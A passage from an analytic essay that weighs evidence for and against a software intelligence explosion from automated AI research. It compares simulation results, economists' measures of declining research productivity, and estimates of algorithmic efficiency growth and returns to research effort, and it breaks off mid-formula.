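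The revenue loop is already running, at least inside AI companies. For now it depends heavily on investors' expectations, because investors supply most of the money that laboratories spend. If better models stopped impressing investors, the loop would weaken even if customers kept paying.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine both kinds of loop in one model: progress in one area of research helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger than the drag from diminishing returns. A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI assumes full automation of software research and automation of 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its curve goes to infinity.

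The 5 per cent figure is surprising because it suggests that a little automation elsewhere could make up for a software loop too weak to sustain itself. However, the simulation starts with software research fully automated, so the six years do not include the time needed to reach that point. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks which resist automation do not change the result if automation advances fast enough. That condition is demanding, and we can't learn from a model whether it will hold.

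Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI research is automated: about 50 per cent for software, about 65 per cent for chip technology, and about 80 per cent for chip production. By these odds, the two chip loops, which people usually treat as secondary, are more likely to sustain acceleration than the software loop. This is presumably partly because a second factory makes as many chips as the first without any new discovery. The odds are judgements about whether progress would accelerate at all, but an acceleration that has to wait for factories could take many years to become dramatic.

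### Simulations of full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate how dramatic the software loop could be. They start from the day an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that 900 times as much thinking goes into research. They assume that the company's stock of chips stays the same and that it never pauses to let people understand the new systems or check that they are safe.

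The simulations depend mainly on three uncertain quantities:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves immediately after automation. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8.
- The return to research is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and it falls steadily as software approaches its limits.
- The distance to those limits is between 6 and 16 factors of ten in efficiency. At recent rates, one factor of ten takes AI about a year, counting progress from both software and computing power.

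Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is only an eightfold speed-up from a 900-fold increase in thinking, partly because the AI researchers would have to share the same chips for experiments and many would duplicate each other's work. In a simple economic model that allows for both problems, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5, for a total of about 15. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers gave answers equivalent to a speed-up of about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below both figures, partly because less capable AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

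The estimate of the distance to the limits is the weakest of the three. They assume that the first fully automated researchers take about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then estimate, with what they describe as a fair amount of guesswork, how far an ideal learner could improve on a human, who spends years on things unrelated to AI research and can learn only so much in a lifetime.

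They drew values at random from these ranges many times and counted how often a given amount of progress fitted into a short period. A year of progress means the combined gains from software and computing power in one year at recent rates. They assume that software has supplied half of those gains, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

| Amount of progress | Chance it fits within a year | Chance it fits within four months |
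|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress in the first year of automated AI research could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and might be more than ten times as fast, but will not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. At three times the recent rate, one year would bring about as much progress as separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. Their view is milder than Yudkowsky's, which they summarise as an explosion that could take years, months, days or even seconds.

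Much of the 60 per cent comes from the initial jump. If software improved at eight times its recent pace for a year and never accelerated further, the result would be four years of overall progress. The later acceleration is gentle on Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions. Each doubling of software at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, and progress begins to slow again after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. Someone who doubts that the return to research is above one could therefore accept a good part of their forecast. But Davidson and Houlden say that ten years of progress in one year requires distant limits and a return that stays high until software gets close to them, and they think it unlikely that both conditions hold.

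### The September 2026 paper

The idea of a software intelligence explosion now has prominent support. Chan and colleagues argue that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible, and that governments should start preparing now because normal policymaking would be too slow once one began. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson.

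They compare how fast research effort could grow with how fast it grew in the past. They estimate that one leading AI company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers, if AI systems reached that level and cost about as much to run as today's do, while leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. After full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took about seventy years to grow by that much. So even if AI research has the same sort of diminishing returns as earlier fields, research effort could grow faster than it did in any of them.

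Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. They take published estimates of the return to AI research, assume full automation, and leave out limits from computing power and data. The first doubling of software quality then takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

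Whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research, but how soon anyone would notice also depends on how much each additional researcher contributes. In the estimates they use, doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. If additional researchers helped only as much as they do in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the same calculation with the same return would give about six years instead of one and a half.

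There is very little evidence on how adding researchers affects progress in a workforce of millions. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The essay nevertheless predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion.

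Chan and colleagues do not claim that an intelligence explosion has begun, or that full automation would be enough to cause one. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, they say AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold, though newer systems are probably getting closer. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop, and no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

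## The view that earlier technologies predict diminishing returns

Most sceptics accept that AI could help to improve AI, but they doubt that each improvement would lead to enough further research to produce the next. Newman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay by a software engineer, illustrates this doubt with the example of manufacturing. Manufacturers put profits into research, which lets them make goods more cheaply, earn more and do more research. If this cycle continued without limit, one company would eventually make everything on Earth and expand to other planets, but no company has taken over the world.

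Newman's explanation is that a dollar of research may return less than a dollar. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year making widgets, and spends $5 million on research that cuts this cost by 3 per cent. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the $5 million, and the savings can't fund a larger second round of research. But these numbers are invented, and if the firm spent $1 billion a year on widgets, the same research would pay for itself in two months. To know which case AI resembles, we need figures from real technologies.

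### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad gives the most systematic version of the sceptical case. In outline, it runs:

1. The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, predicts that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours.
2. Growth like this is extraordinary, so the hypothesis starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence.
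3. Beyond some point, good ideas get harder to find in almost every field.
4. A single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
5. Growth eventually runs into scarce resources and the laws of physics.
6. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, so exponential growth in intelligence would take even faster growth in computing.
7. The leading arguments for the hypothesis don't overcome these difficulties, so we should not put much confidence in it.

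The second step places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. Thorstad says they must do more than show that one is possible or offer a few suggestive considerations, though he doesn't claim that one is physically impossible. The demand is reasonable for the forecasts he has in mind. In one model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

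More modest forecasts carry a lighter burden of proof. Davidson and Houlden think a year of automated research could well bring three years' worth of progress, which doesn't require AI to surpass us as far as we surpass mice. Thorstad himself sets aside some weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. Anyone who says an intelligence explosion cannot happen also takes on a burden of proof, as François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, did in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*.

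For the last step, Thorstad examines the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only somewhat better at design, but he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show whether the proportion would hold through many generations of machines. Also, some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer, so the example concerns design ability more than intelligence. Both objections seem right, and they mean Chalmers's example gives the thesis very little support.

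Steps 4 and 5 are true but give little indication of how fast progress could be before it slows. Suppose engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the remaining tenth at all. The whole process can then become at most ten times faster. But AI research at ten times its present speed would still produce years of advances within months, which is what Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion. Physical limits can also leave room for a lot of progress. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so they can't keep shrinking for long, but they shrank for half a century before that became a difficulty. The argument therefore depends mostly on steps 3 and 6.

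### How much harder research has become

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. People catch the fish in the shallows first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. Better fishermen don't refill the pond, so he expects AI researchers to face the same diminishing returns as human ones. He allows a partial exception, which is that AI systems would cope much better with the growing body of earlier discoveries that human researchers need longer and longer training to master.

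Bloom and colleagues provide the most thorough measurements of the decline. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. Research productivity is the technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers.

Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35 per cent a year, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It fell further in the US economy as a whole. Research effort there has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but the economy's productivity now grows more slowly than it did then, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41.

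Farming and medicine show the same pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Over much of that period, research on corn seed grew more than twentyfold on the narrower of Bloom and colleagues' two measures, but the growth of yields did not rise lastingly. Research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, and research productivity fell by a factor of about five. Cancer research fits the pattern less neatly, because the years of life saved per 100,000 people per published clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s, before falling from more than eight to just over one by 2006.

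Thorstad adds an even steeper decline in drug research, from more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Returns have fallen in so many fields that it would be rash to expect AI research to avoid this entirely.

These figures don't show why productivity fell. Ideas may have become harder to find, or large research forces may waste more effort. Yudkowsky favours the second explanation in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), where he blames the recent record of science largely on human bureaucracies. He also mentions a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online. The match illustrates well how badly human minds can combine. But bureaucracy would have to explain the fall in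 research productivity at seed companies and chip makers as well as at universities, and a workforce of a million AI researchers might have coordination problems too.

### The return implied by Moore's law

The 18-fold rise in research effort is probably the sceptics' most quoted number, but it implies a high return to research. Chip density doubled every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Effort doubled a little over four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. The yearly growth rates give the same ratio, since density grew by about 35 per cent a year and effort by about 7 per cent.

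Each doubling of density took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Over 43 years, the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, while density rose about three-million-fold.

Suppose that chip research effort had instead doubled whenever chip density doubled. The first doubling takes two years. The next needs 14 per cent more work but gets twice the effort, so it takes about 14 months. The one after that takes about 8 months, and an infinite series of such doublings would take less than five years in total. Ideas get harder to find at every step, as Bloom and colleagues report, but progress still accelerates. In reality, research effort rose by only about 14 per cent per doubling, which was just enough to keep density growing at a constant rate.

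Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true, but in a self-improving system, research effort would grow over the same cycles. Chip research became 18 times harder while chips became millions of times denser. If research effort had grown as much as chip density, the added difficulty would have offset only a small part of that growth.

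The same figures weaken Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom assumed that computing had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean each unit of improvement gets easier in proportion to the level already reached. If more intelligent systems also apply proportionately more effort, growth goes to infinity. Thorstad correctly objects that effort was far from constant. He concludes that hardware improvements have been getting harder, but that depends on what counts as one improvement. A doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, but it also added about three million times as many transistors to the same area, so each extra transistor took less than 1/100,000 as much research.

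Bostrom's equation measures progress in units of improvement, so the last of these figures is the right one to use. If we correct the value for effort and leave everything else unchanged, growth still reaches infinity in a finite time, only somewhat later. Thorstad needs step 6, the claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, to block Bostrom's conclusion.

Newman makes a related mistake in the other direction. He describes Moore's law as a case of Wright's law and infers that each improvement of a given size takes twice the investment of the last. That may be true of the number of units a factory has to produce, but the research effort needed for each such improvement in chips rose by about 14 per cent.

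A return of five is probably too high, though. Dividing research spending by wages treats a million dollars' worth of computers as a fixed amount of researchers' time, but the same money, even after adjusting for wages, bought much better computers in 2014 than in 1971. Chip makers also used advances in optics, chemistry and physics that other people paid for. Counting these inputs would show that effort grew faster, which would lower the return. The return would have to fall to one before progress stopped accelerating when effort keeps pace with the technology.

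### Whether density is the right thing to measure

Sceptics have a better answer, that chip density does not measure the ability to do research. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and says anyone who believes they did should explain what "intelligent" means here and why such an increase would make machines better at designing other machines. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

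The computer scientist Ed Felten had used chess to make the same argument in a January 2018 post for CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre. Felten wrote that the best chess programs had gained Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, while both the computers and the algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a much more intelligent machine would be only slightly better at designing its successor.

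Felten models diminishing returns with a formula in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. If intelligence starts at 10, a machine a thousand times more intelligent would gain intelligence only four times as fast. Growth would be only slightly faster than linear, so there would be no explosion. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible, given what he knows of computational complexity theory, but says nobody can be sure. He also thinks people who predict an explosion should have to show why machine design would be different.

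The chess result depends heavily on the choice of scale. A player who is 100 Elo points stronger can expect to win 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount, so a lead of 1,000 points means odds of more than 300 to 1. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Both scales are valid, but neither measures how much useful research a better system would do.

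The return for chips has the same weakness. If Bloom and colleagues had measured how narrow transistors are instead of how many fit in a given area, the return would have been half as large, because halving the width quadruples the number that fit. To interpret a return, we also need to know how much extra research each doubling of the technology produces. With a return of five, the loop sustains itself if doubling the density of chips increases research effort by more than about 14 per cent.

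Doubling chip density might make AI researchers 14 per cent more numerous or more able, which it doesn't do for human chip engineers. A company whose chips can do twice as much computing can run about twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if no copy is more intelligent. Step 6 of Thorstad's argument therefore doesn't rule out acceleration, because it concerns how intelligent each system is, not how many there are. A sceptic can still say that extra copies add little without new ideas or experiments, and the history of chips doesn't show whether that is true.

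The figures for the whole economy support the sceptics much more clearly. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a return of about a third, meaning that each doubling of the economy's productivity takes about three doublings of research effort. If AI research had the same return, every doubling of the technology would have to increase research effort about eightfold to keep progress from slowing, so self-improvement would fizzle out under almost any assumptions.

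It isn't obvious which of the two returns is the better guide. Moore's law became famous because it was an exceptional success, so its return is one of the most favourable on record. The economy-wide figure is an unfavourable case, because it includes activities such as haircuts and building work that research has hardly touched, and because productivity statistics miss part of what research achieves. Returns of five and one third differ by a factor of 15 and lie on opposite sides of the dividing line. With that much variation, the sceptics can't simply say that history predicts a slowdown, nor can their opponents rely on Moore's law. Estimates from AI software itself would be more useful than either figure.

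Felten also argues that Moore's law has increased computing power about ten-billion-fold, by his estimate, without fundamentally changing human existence. Each doubling helps a little with finding drugs or evaluating treatments, but health improves slowly, like a savings account earning 1 per cent interest. This is a good reason to expect ordinary life to change more slowly than AI does. It is weaker evidence about the speed of AI progress, because an AI system could become much better at AI research while its effect on health stayed modest.

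### Earlier technologies that helped to make their successors

Chips are one of many technologies that have contributed to their own improvement. Chollet's essay, which MIRI's reply quotes at length, lists manufacturing robots that make better robots, empires whose conquests pay for larger armies, and investors whose profits give them more to invest. He considers science the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He thinks self-improving systems improve in a straight line or along an S-curve, because bottlenecks appear and other people react against whatever is growing.

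Yudkowsky replies that world economic output refutes this, since it has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. He broadly agrees that science has recently advanced linearly. He also objects that a category broad enough to include both investing and AI is too broad to be useful. The neutrons in a nuclear weapon also form a positive feedback loop, and they multiply far faster than an investor's savings. Chollet's list of slow loops can therefore support the conclusion that a feedback loop is not enough for an explosion, but it doesn't show that the next loop will be slow.

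Three technologies help explain what was missing from the earlier loops. The oldest is the machine tool. A lathe can cut an accurate screw only if the screw that guides its cutting edge is accurate. From around 1800, toolmakers such as Henry Maudslay used their best lathes to cut better screws, then built those screws into better lathes. Precision improved greatly over the following century. But at every stage, skilled toolmakers had to find the remaining errors and work out how to correct them, and better lathes didn't make them think faster.

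A modern chip has far too many transistors for engineers to place by hand, so design software running on earlier chips does most of the placing. Suppose that software accounts for 80 per cent of the time needed to design a chip and engineers account for the other 20. Faster chips shorten only the software's part, so they can speed up design at most fivefold. The new chip must also be manufactured, and Newman thinks that manufacturing is what limits chips.

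Lathes and chip-design software fit the idea that these loops stayed limited because people did an essential share of the work. Compilers don't fit it as well. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run, and many compilers can translate their own code. Suppose a programmer finds a way to make translated programs run 10 per cent faster and adds it to the compiler. Once the new compiler has translated itself, it also runs about 10 per cent faster. If it translates itself again, the result is the same program. No person has to take part in this loop, but it still stops, because a compiler can't invent another improvement.

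The comparison with earlier technologies therefore depends on who supplies the new ideas, which counting the hours people still work can miss. An AI system that writes nearly all of a laboratory's code might resemble a very good compiler if people still choose every research direction. A system that chose good directions itself would be unlike any of the three earlier technologies.

Newman's list also includes biological evolution, in which people played no part. A fitter species has a larger population, which produces more mutations for natural selection to act on. Evolution has even improved some of its own mechanisms, including mutation rates and the way animals choose mates. It has run for billions of years without exploding, so removing people from a loop does not guarantee that it will speed up. But mutations are random and their results take a generation to appear, so evolution is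 a poor model of a research laboratory. Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from part of the same history, arguing that human ancestors would not have kept evolving larger brains for millions of years unless each increase brought a growing benefit. That evidence is indirect, and it concerns brains improved by evolution rather than brains improving themselves.

The most important exception to the sceptics' list is the loop between economic output and population, which Roodman and Davidson say accelerated for thousands of years. In this loop, unlike those of lathes, compilers and chips, growth produced more inventors. This supports the view that the human share of the work kept the other loops slow, but it is only one case, and its early data are poor.

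Newman estimates that if AI systems can do half of the tasks in AI research, people can move to the other half, which is loosely equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. If AI systems can do 90 per cent, the effect is like having ten times as many. At 100 per cent, the limit becomes the number of chips available to run AI researchers, and he guesses that the workforce would grow about a hundredfold, so most of the gain would come from automating the last 10 per cent of tasks.

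He still doesn't expect an explosion at that stage, because the company would have too few chips to test all the ideas and research would keep getting harder. Progress might double for several years, or automation might only keep the existing pace going a little longer. If AI systems later became much better researchers than people, he thinks either rapid acceleration or a slowdown is conceivable. His conclusion is modest and easier to defend than Chollet's.

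Newman wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model and, as he saw it, AI did only routine coding and some preparation of training data. He suggested watching whether AI moved up to tasks such as improving training algorithms, whether the best models still depended on data from people, and whether AI stayed cheap to run. Above all, he would compare the pace of progress with growth in research spending. He considered it evidence against an explosion if progress continued only because spending grew exponentially. By this test, the chip industry's record from 1971 to 2014 would count against one, because its progress depended on exponentially growing effort. But that effort doubled only about once a decade while chip density doubled every two years, so the ratio between the two growth rates is much more informative than the fact that spending had to rise.

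## How quickly AI software research gets harder

The return on research effort, calculated by dividing a technology's growth by the growth of research effort, was about five for chips and about a third for the whole economy. A software intelligence explosion would depend on the return in AI software, which researchers have estimated in much the same way. Their estimates range from below one to above one, mainly because nobody has measured the growth of AI software or of the research effort behind it well.

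### From two growth rates to a return

If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the return is one. In general,

return to research = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effort)

The formula uses logarithms because the return is measured in doublings. A technology that improves ninefold a year doubles only twice as often as one that improves threefold.

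This works only if efficiency grows at a roughly steady rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain why with a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder as the technology advances, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. The return is λ/β. When A grows at a constant rate, the growth in effort offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The return therefore equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort.

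When growth isn't steady, the ratio can be badly wrong. A laboratory that stops hiring and buying chips will still make some discoveries the next year, and because its effort has not grown, the formula gives an infinite return. If a laboratory multiplies its staff by ten within a year, much of the progress comes later, so the ratio is too low. This is a growing problem for AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

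### How fast the algorithms have improved

The most widely used figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95 per cent interval roughly 5 to 14 months), so that efficiency grew about threefold a year. The paper uses data on about 231 language models, including each model's size, the amount of text used to train it, and how well it predicted text from standard collections such as Wikipedia. It assumes that a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more data, and that this advantage grows by the same percentage every year. The estimate comes from the percentage that best fits the data.

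That figure describes past progress and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Post-training has become much more important since then. The figure also can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, because the method assumes a constant rate.

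Two other figures seem to support it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about four times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about three times a year based on the falling price of open models. But a model's price and the compute needed to train it can fall at different rates, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 paper, surveys the newer estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Most are higher, and all are very uncertain. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval for his own threefold figure runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. A 2025 study he worked on gives sixfold growth by its main method, and 10- or 20-fold by two others. It can also be unclear which stages of training an estimate covers. Ho lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin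 and Becker as threefold and mostly about pretraining, while Cunningham and colleagues list it as 3.5-fold for the whole training process.

One common way to measure progress in AI software is to plot the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability and see how fast the line falls. This can produce absurd results when there are few models to plot. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 244 million in a year.

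MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies a version of this method to models from 2023 to 2025, including their post-training, and finds growth of 16 to 60 times a year. This figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers can match a capability partly by training a small model on a larger model's output, which doesn't help them surpass the larger model. Leading laboratories probably can't improve on their own best models as quickly.

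At the other extreme, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual improvements by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues give its rates of progress for pretraining as 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, because some improvements help much more in large training runs.

Ho's best guess for the whole training process is tenfold a year, and he puts an 80 per cent chance on the true figure being between twofold and fiftyfold. He says this guess might change from one day to the next.

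| What the estimate measures | Efficiency growth per year | Return if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Mostly pretraining, 2025 study | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| All training, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2.5 to 3.7 |

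### How much the measurements matter

The last column of the table uses Cunningham and colleagues' figure for research effort. They note that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total number of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so they assume total effort triples each year. This figure and the 2024 figure for efficiency together give a return of exactly one.

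If research effort triples each year, raising annual efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold about doubles the return, from 1 to 2.1, rather than raising it several-fold as the Epoch AI essay claims. That is still enough to turn steady progress into rapid acceleration in the simple case where research effort grows in step with efficiency. The return depends just as much on how fast effort grows. If efficiency triples each year, the return is 1.6 when effort doubles and 0.7 when effort grows fivefold.

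The choice of figures could reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Using a return of one, which they calculated from two rounded numbers, they find that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra ECI point to raise research effort by 15 per cent. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9 per cent, based on what Anthropic's engineers say about how much AI helps them. If the return were 2.1 and everything else stayed the same, the required increase would be about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. If the return were 0.4, the required increase would be about 40 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstate the help they get, so the true increase may be well below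 9 per cent.

The efficiency figure covers models from across the field between 2012 and 2023, whereas the staff figures come from a few companies since 2022. If the whole field grew more slowly in the 2010s than those companies have grown recently, the return in that period was above one. The tenfold figure, however, can make the return look too high. It includes gains from better training data, which AI companies partly buy from outside suppliers, so a count of their own staff and chips misses some of the effort behind it.

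### Returns in other kinds of software

Other kinds of software have longer records of progress than language models do. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use several of these records in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), taking most of their estimates from Epoch AI.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
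| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition more relevant to leading AI systems than the other examples. But the 5th to 95th percentile range for its return is 0.8 to 2.4, so even here we can't tell whether the return is above or below one. The estimate also uses the number of researchers in the field to measure effort, and the true uncertainty is wider if that is the wrong measure.

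The estimate for algorithms in general is the weakest. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an estimated return of 4 (28 divided by 7). But close to half of the families hardly improved, so the median is only just inside the group that did, and a slightly different selection of algorithms could have given a return near zero. Eth and Davidson warn readers to be especially sceptical of this figure.

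They then adjust the estimates upwards for two reasons. They think the return could be up to twice as high because better training algorithms combine with other improvements, such as methods that make a finished model think faster. It could plausibly double again because software research also produces entirely new abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture. After these adjustments, their best guess is a return of about 1 to 4.

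Finally, they lower the range to about 0.5–2, because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips. Past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments, and could look for easy improvements at each new scale of training. Both upward adjustments and this reduction are judgements, and any one of them could move the return across the dividing line.

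Progress can be fast even when the return is below one. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, fully automated research takes a month to double the quality of AI software the first time. If the return is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in about 300 days, and progress then slows further. If the return is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, so the same improvement takes about 75 days, and the doublings keep getting faster until the return falls.

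### Why the estimates are fragile

Erdil and colleagues call dividing one growth rate by another the naive method, and consider it suitable for rough estimates. More advanced statistical methods can make better use of the data, but they can't resolve the uncertainty about what to count as research effort.

In computer chess, for example, effort could mean the people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. Suppose the first group grows from 10 people to 80 while the second grows from 1,000 to 2,000, and chess programs become eight times as efficient. Efficiency has then doubled three times, which gives a return of one if effort means the smaller group, which also doubled three times, and a return of three if it means the larger group, which doubled once. This choice matters a lot for AI because small groups in new fields tend to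 grow especially fast, since they start from almost nothing.

Researchers may also leave out computing power for experiments, which probably contributed to past software progress. If they count only people, they attribute all of that progress to them. Efficiency is uncertain too, because researchers have to infer it from a model of how performance depends on compute and data. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. He now calls this clearly false, and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the paper's estimate.

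If a measure of research effort is good, a model that includes it should fit the record of progress better than one in which effort makes no difference. Erdil and colleagues report that often none of the available measures passes this test. Research may still have an effect, but it is hard to detect because effort and efficiency have often both grown fairly smoothly. Much of the evidence for any particular return to research effort therefore comes from the assumption that the chosen measure of effort caused the progress.

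The assumption of steady growth is doubtful as well. Stockfish, a free chess program whose progress Erdil and colleagues tracked from 2013 to 2024, improved sharply in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. In language models, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gains they measured (on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's models. If that is right, the average rate over a decade is a poor measure of progress in the years between such changes, and an estimate can depend on whether its period includes one.

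The evidence as a whole is compatible with a return from about 0.4 to well above 2. A return as low as the economy-wide figure looks unlikely for AI software, but a slowdown is still possible.

### Limits on efficiency

The return may also have changed by the time AI systems can do all the research. It is zero at the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, because further improvement is impossible. Like Davidson and Houlden, Eth and Davidson doubt that the first fully automated researchers will be close to that limit. Eth and Davidson add that if full automation comes sooner, less of the available improvement will have been used up, and an explosion is more likely.

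How long acceleration lasts depends on the starting return and the distance to the limit. Suppose that efficiency can still improve 100-million-fold, and that the return falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement until it reaches zero. If the return starts at 2.1, it stays above one until efficiency has improved more than 10,000-fold. If it starts at 1.2, it falls below one after an improvement of only about 20-fold. Nobody knows whether the return would fall this evenly. It could stay high until just before the limit, or fall early because the remaining ideas are much harder.

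### Running out of easy improvements

AI systems could also run out of improvements they are able to find long before any physical limit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. Human researchers can reach every branch. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, pick faster and more cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

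s × e^(−h−a) + (1 − s) × e^(−h)

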